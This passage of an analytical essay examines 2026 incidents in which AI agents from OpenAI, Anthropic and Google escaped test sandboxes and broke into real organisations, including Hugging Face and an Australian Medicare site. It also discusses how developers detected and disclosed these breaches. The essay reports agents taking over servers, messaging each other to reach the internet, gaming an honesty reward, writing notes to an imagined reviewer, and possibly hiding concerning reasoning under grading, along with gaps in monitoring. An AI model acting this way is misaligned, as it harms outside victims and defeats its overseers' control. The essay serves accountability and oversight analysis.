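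Redwood thinks these tests would have revealed a large effect but could have missed a small, important one. Two graders that can't see the reasoning but have slightly different instructions might disagree about 3% of the time. In that case, OpenAI could not have noticed if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

Redwood imagines a model that mentions a dangerous goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that penalizes it each time. The penalty would apply in 1.5% × 0.1% of episodes, or 15 in every million. The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its reasoning, so the monitoring measure would stay the same. Training runs are so large that this share could still amount to more training than most published experiments on the subject have used. Redwood puts the chance that the exposure made the models suppress concerning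 statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. It adds that monitors would probably still catch such a model when it tried to do something harmful, so the larger loss would be the evidence that something was wrong with it.

OpenAI ran further experiments in which it deliberately trained on the chain of thought, and all but one had more affected episodes than any released model. Redwood finds the experiments convincing for the properties they measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It would like OpenAI to test whether training removes rare admissions of bad intent, which might disappear faster.

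Much of this assessment depends on what OpenAI chose to share. OpenAI showed Redwood an early draft of the post, answered Redwood's most important questions and revised the post in response to its main criticisms. But some of OpenAI's assurances rest on unpublished evidence, and it treats the scale of its training as commercially sensitive. Redwood considers the post very reasonable if readers assume the best about what OpenAI left out, somewhat weaker if they ignore claims without published support, and not convincing at all if they assume OpenAI selected its evidence to reassure them.

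## AI agents that broke into outside systems: who found out, and who gets credit

When an AI model breaks into somebody else's computers, the victim has a chance to notice, whereas nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could have noticed that a grader was reading a model's reasoning. In 2026, models from several developers broke into outside systems while working as agents, carrying out long tasks by running programs, searching the web and using other tools. In each case the developer was training or testing the model, and nobody had asked it to attack the real victim.

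Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 in *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its network. Its monitoring had caught the intrusion and it had told law enforcement, but it did not know whose system was responsible. Five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but they got out and looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers.

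### How one discovery led to the others

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July and had found three breaches by the next day. In all three, its Claude models broke into real companies during exercises in which their task was to break into fictional ones. The exercises were run with Irregular, an outside security firm. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

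Anthropic told Irregular about the problem on 27 July. Irregular had run similar tests for other developers and told them about the same problem in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model guessed a password.

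OpenAI also searched its past records after the Hugging Face attack. It found that one of its agents had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching spending on medicines (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

| Incident | Breach (2026) | Who found it first | When the developer knew | When the victim heard from the developer | When the public knew |
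|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July (attack), 21 July (culprit) |
| OpenAI's agent at Medicare | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Claude models at three organisations | April onwards | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach | 30 July |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic | August | By September | September |
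| Gemini at three companies | May | Apparently Irregular | Late July | By 18 September | 18 September, after a press report |

In four of the five rows, the developer or its contractor seems to have found the breach before the victim did. But the searches that found these breaches began only after Hugging Face had caught an intruder. They show that the developers could find breaches once they had a reason to look, but provide little evidence about the monitoring the developers relied on before that.

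Anthropic's staff found the three breaches within a day, although the evidence had been in the company's records for up to three months. Anthropic's later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), explains that the company had monitored some high-risk tests in real time but had generally run automated reviews only on a sample of transcripts (full records of what a model wrote and did) afterwards.

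Random sampling is a poor way to find breaches this rare. They occurred in 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 100 runs would have had about a 0.4% chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic would have had to sample about 39% of the runs to have a 95% chance. A developer that wants to catch a handful of serious breaches has to check nearly every run, at least with automated tools.

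Even the full review missed a January breach by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts to examine, and the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access that included the breach. Staff found these runs in August, about seven months after the breach, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to examine the incidents.

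Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This resembles a test with planted violations, but with only four of them. A search that catches only half of all breaches would still find all four about one time in 16. The people who designed the search also knew what the four incidents looked like.

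### Why victims' silence proves little

The regulator in the earlier example learned most from the absence of outside discoveries, provided that outsiders were looking. Few of the victims here had noticed the intrusions. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected its models, and the Australian government had not detected the Medicare breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it.

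Of these four victims, only Hugging Face had detected the intrusion. Four cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they are a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as evidence that a developer's agents have behaved. A victim that notices a break-in may also blame an ordinary criminal. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it but still could not identify the system's owner.

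Outsiders can find evidence that a developer has kept to itself. In September, researchers published an account of roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks and acknowledged the day after the researchers published that it had not disclosed it. Until then, the public could not have learned from OpenAI's disclosures that the company had detected the episode.

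### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The table gives 20 July as the date OpenAI knew, but staff had seen signs of trouble much earlier. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents had been leaving messages for one another on an internal server since May, and by 26 May some had used that server to reach the internet without permission. An internal team noticed both behaviours at about that time.

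On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff on call traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test could continue. The server became unavailable on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that agents had taken control of it with administrator privileges. The responders took the server offline, rebuilt it and blocked some of the routes the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route, and three days later they began the attack on Hugging Face's production systems.

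OpenAI's detective controls therefore worked several times before the attack, if they only had to draw someone's attention to a problem. They failed by GAO's standard, which requires someone to correct the problem promptly. The people who found the 27 June activity knew which test had caused it, and stopping that test would at least have interrupted the agents' work two weeks before the breach. OpenAI concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

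An auditor would ask whether the staff on call broke a rule or followed a poor one. OpenAI's remedies suggest that clear instructions were missing, since the company is defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who may stop a test. If no such rules existed in June, the fault was mainly in the design of the response, as it was with the pump company's approval step. OpenAI also says the importance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response, so information that one team had in May had not reached the people who needed it in July.

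OpenAI raised its last alert on 19 July, when its security tool detected unusual activity in the company's own systems. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials. The responders investigated well, but they were lucky to have an alert, because it was set off by the agents' actions against OpenAI's own systems, which were not part of the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have had no alert to investigate.

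OpenAI's link to the intrusion might soon have come to light anyway, because Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which searches models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the judgment knowing what the attack looked like. The alert would also have helped only if it changed what staff did, and the alert on 27 June did not. The stronger fix is a new rule that staff must pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The June alert was not false, so the rule would have favoured stopping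 the test.

### How the developers explained their controls

The title of OpenAI's first announcement described a partnership with Hugging Face to address a "security incident during model evaluation". By its August technical report, OpenAI (2026) had updated that page with details of outside reviewers and was discussing failures in its containment, response and training. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights evidence that OpenAI may have rewarded the behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their intended tools did not work, and some earned high scores for it. Training may therefore have made the models harder for preventive controls to restrain.

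Anthropic revised its explanation more openly. In July it argued that Claude had reasonably mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise, and it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment means the model behaves as its developers intend. On this account, Anthropic mainly had to fix its test environment.

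By 31 August the company no longer thought that operational mistakes explained everything, and it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence. In September it said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. It had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts while altering the evidence they saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

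Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and partly to recklessness. The change affects the remedy, because closing an internet connection fixes a faulty test environment but not a model that would behave the same way wherever it next found a connection. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe.

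In its July account, Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic now thinks the good ending may have been luck. One good outcome had influenced its assessment of the model's behaviour, much as a successful operation had influenced the students' assessment of a surgeon's decision.

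Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, likewise said that Gemini had stopped in all three cases. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce the incidents because, in its view, its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be true if the checks were meant to limit damage after a break-in, but the model had already entered three companies' systems, and two months or more passed before Irregular told Google. Three stops also can't show how often Gemini would stop in the same situation. Anthropic's reruns suggest that a developer should test this before taking credit for the stops.

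Google made sure the three companies knew and said it had notified authorities, but the public learned of the breaches from a newspaper. Google's reason for not telling the public depended on an assessment outsiders would have wanted to check.

### Problems caught before anyone outside was harmed

Anthropic had caught a different problem early enough to prevent harm. In February it noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

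Anthropic lost three days of training to the error, and no outsider had to repair anything. This kind of catch most deserves to count as a success, because the company acted before the harm that the control was meant to prevent. It does not show how many similar problems went unnoticed. Anthropic introduced a month-long freeze in April, partly because of the accidental grading of chains of thought. During the freeze, it flagged problems in more than 10% of its production training environments (training tasks together with their tools and graders).

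Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use. OpenAI's staff had similarly let the June test continue after a correct alert. A detection rate that counts only what the software flags would not include this kind of failure. If software flags 90% of faulty environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of those flags, the company removes only 60% of the faulty environments.

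OpenAI delayed the release of its next model, Astra, while it re-examined its safety practices. A delay can protect customers, but checks before release would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage there. That model was also running without the safeguards OpenAI gives its products. An agent that can reach the internet may already have harmed somebody by the time testing reveals a violation.

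### What outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI commissioned METR and Redwood Research to assess the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's finding that about 700 agents took part, where earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

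According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the reviewers to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. That period includes the attack but begins after the May observations, the June alert and the discovery of 5 July. The reviewers could study how the agents behaved, but their assignment left out the decisions that matter most to whether OpenAI's controls functioned. Readers depend on OpenAI's own report for those decisions, and it does disclose the missed warnings.

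Anthropic's agreement with METR looks broader. It gives METR access to employees, who may share confidential information, and to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. It lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. The wider access should make a favourable finding more credible, though METR will still depend on Anthropic for the records.

Testers can also find violations themselves. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, unlike in Irregular's faulty exercises.

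Both companies paused some of their work after the incidents. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some riskier training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that most of that work has since resumed under new safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing".

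Some evidence suggests that newer models behave better. When Anthropic recreated a faulty exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even 30% is too high for developers to rely on the models' restraint. Anthropic also found that one type of new monitor would still have missed one of the original incidents.

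### Australia's response to the Medicare breach

The Australian government's main complaint was that OpenAI took too long to tell it. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that Anthony Albanese criticized both the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. OpenAI had emailed an address that members of the public use to report security problems. The company said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts".

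The email reached Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, early on 10 September, according to documents that the government released in November and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The security team opened it about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The team confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

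These delays show that the government also had trouble with detection and escalation, though they don't excuse OpenAI's own delays. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had missed the intrusion. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The government is nevertheless considering whether the breach was a crime.

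At the Sydney hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI's response "was not good enough" and that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Jo Briskey, who chairs the parliamentary committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said the company had learned to tell people even when it had only partial information.

A company that discloses a breach early may have to correct its explanation later, as Anthropic did. Within three days of finding the breaches, Anthropic told the organisations it could reach, and within six it told the public. Its first account correctly told the organisations that somebody had entered their systems, which was what they needed to know to secure their computers without waiting to learn why the model had done it. OpenAI could have told Services Australia about the vulnerability in August and sent its analysis later.

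### Two breaches, four tests

The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches are useful to compare because OpenAI was responsible for both. A victim discovered the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told that victim about the agents the same day it connected them to the attack. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach itself but took at least 29 days to tell the victim. Auditors, American prosecutors, environmental regulators and British courts would give credit differently, if their rules applied to AI agents.

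| Test | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's test: could the controls miss something serious? | Serious weakness | Serious weakness |
| American credit for telling the authorities first | At most partial | Possibly full, if the delay was reasonable |
| EPA discount for self-reported violations | None: too late and too harmful | None: at least eight days late |
| British defence of adequate procedures | Probably fails | Probably fails |

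Under AS 2201, an auditor would consider what the same weakness could have allowed, rather than the modest harm at Medicare. OpenAI's agent had been able to run instructions on a government server without a password. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, so the weakness was not confined to one website. OpenAI's later discovery of the incident would not show that its controls had worked, because staff found it during a special search and not in their normal work.

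The auditor could still reach a more favorable conclusion at the end of the year if OpenAI's new monitoring had run for long enough by then and passed her tests. The comparison with financial accounts no longer holds here. Investors may lose nothing if a company corrects an error before publishing its figures, but Hugging Face had to rebuild its systems however well OpenAI's controls worked by December.

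Credit under the Justice Department's self-disclosure policy depends on who tells the department first. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, so OpenAI's announcement might count at best as what McDermott calls a "near miss". Nobody else seems to have known about the Medicare incident, so OpenAI's disclosure of it would more plausibly count as voluntary. The policy also requires reasonably prompt disclosure, though a company can argue that it needed a month to investigate. The company must also disclose to the right office, and a public inbox might not qualify.

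The EPA's rule is less flexible about time. A company has 21 days from discovery to disclose a violation. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had until 2 September at the latest, but it wrote on 10 September. The Hugging Face notice easily met the deadline, but the EPA gives no credit when an outsider has already found the violation or when the violation has caused serious harm.

A British jury would consider only what OpenAI had in place when the agents broke in, so neither the same-day notice nor the later search would help its defence. In the Hugging Face case, the prosecution would point to the alert that staff had cleared two weeks earlier. In the Medicare case, OpenAI could say that it had not expected an agent researching health spending to attack a government website. But it had run the agent without the safeguards in its public models, and three weeks before, a team had seen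 other agents reach the internet without permission.

On these analogies, OpenAI has its best chance of credit from prosecutors in the Medicare case, which drew the harshest criticism from politicians. By contrast, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, quickly said he believed there was no malicious intent, although the intruders had taken credentials and private code from his company. This may be partly because prosecutors reward a company for telling them something they don't know, while a victim wants to hear soon enough to protect itself.

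### When a duty to report should begin

The Australian government is considering a law that would require companies to report cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic told the parliamentary committee they would welcome one. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said the company would already notify Australian authorities within days. OpenAI has set itself targets for public reports. According to a ministerial staff member's email, which cites news coverage, these are six business days for incidents "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those needing a minor investigation. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the shorter target leaves it considerable freedom.

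OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A law requiring companies to report breaches within a few days of discovery could have removed most of the reporting delay, but it would not have shortened the time OpenAI took to find the breach. It would also set no deadline for breaches a company never looked for, and Arlen's model explains why some companies might then prefer not to look.

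OpenAI has said that it spends more than $500,000 a day on its review, in which AI models search about 50 petabytes of data. A legislature could require developers to search the records of any agent that can reach the internet, and to test the search on known breaches. That would give it some basis for treating a company that searched and reported nothing differently from one that had not searched.

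A reporting law would also need to name a recipient. Staff checked Services Australia's inbox daily, but the email did not alert the rest of government that an AI company had found the breach in its own records. A single office that receives such reports around the clock would have cost Australia little, and could have cut several days from the nine it took for the prime minister's office to find out.
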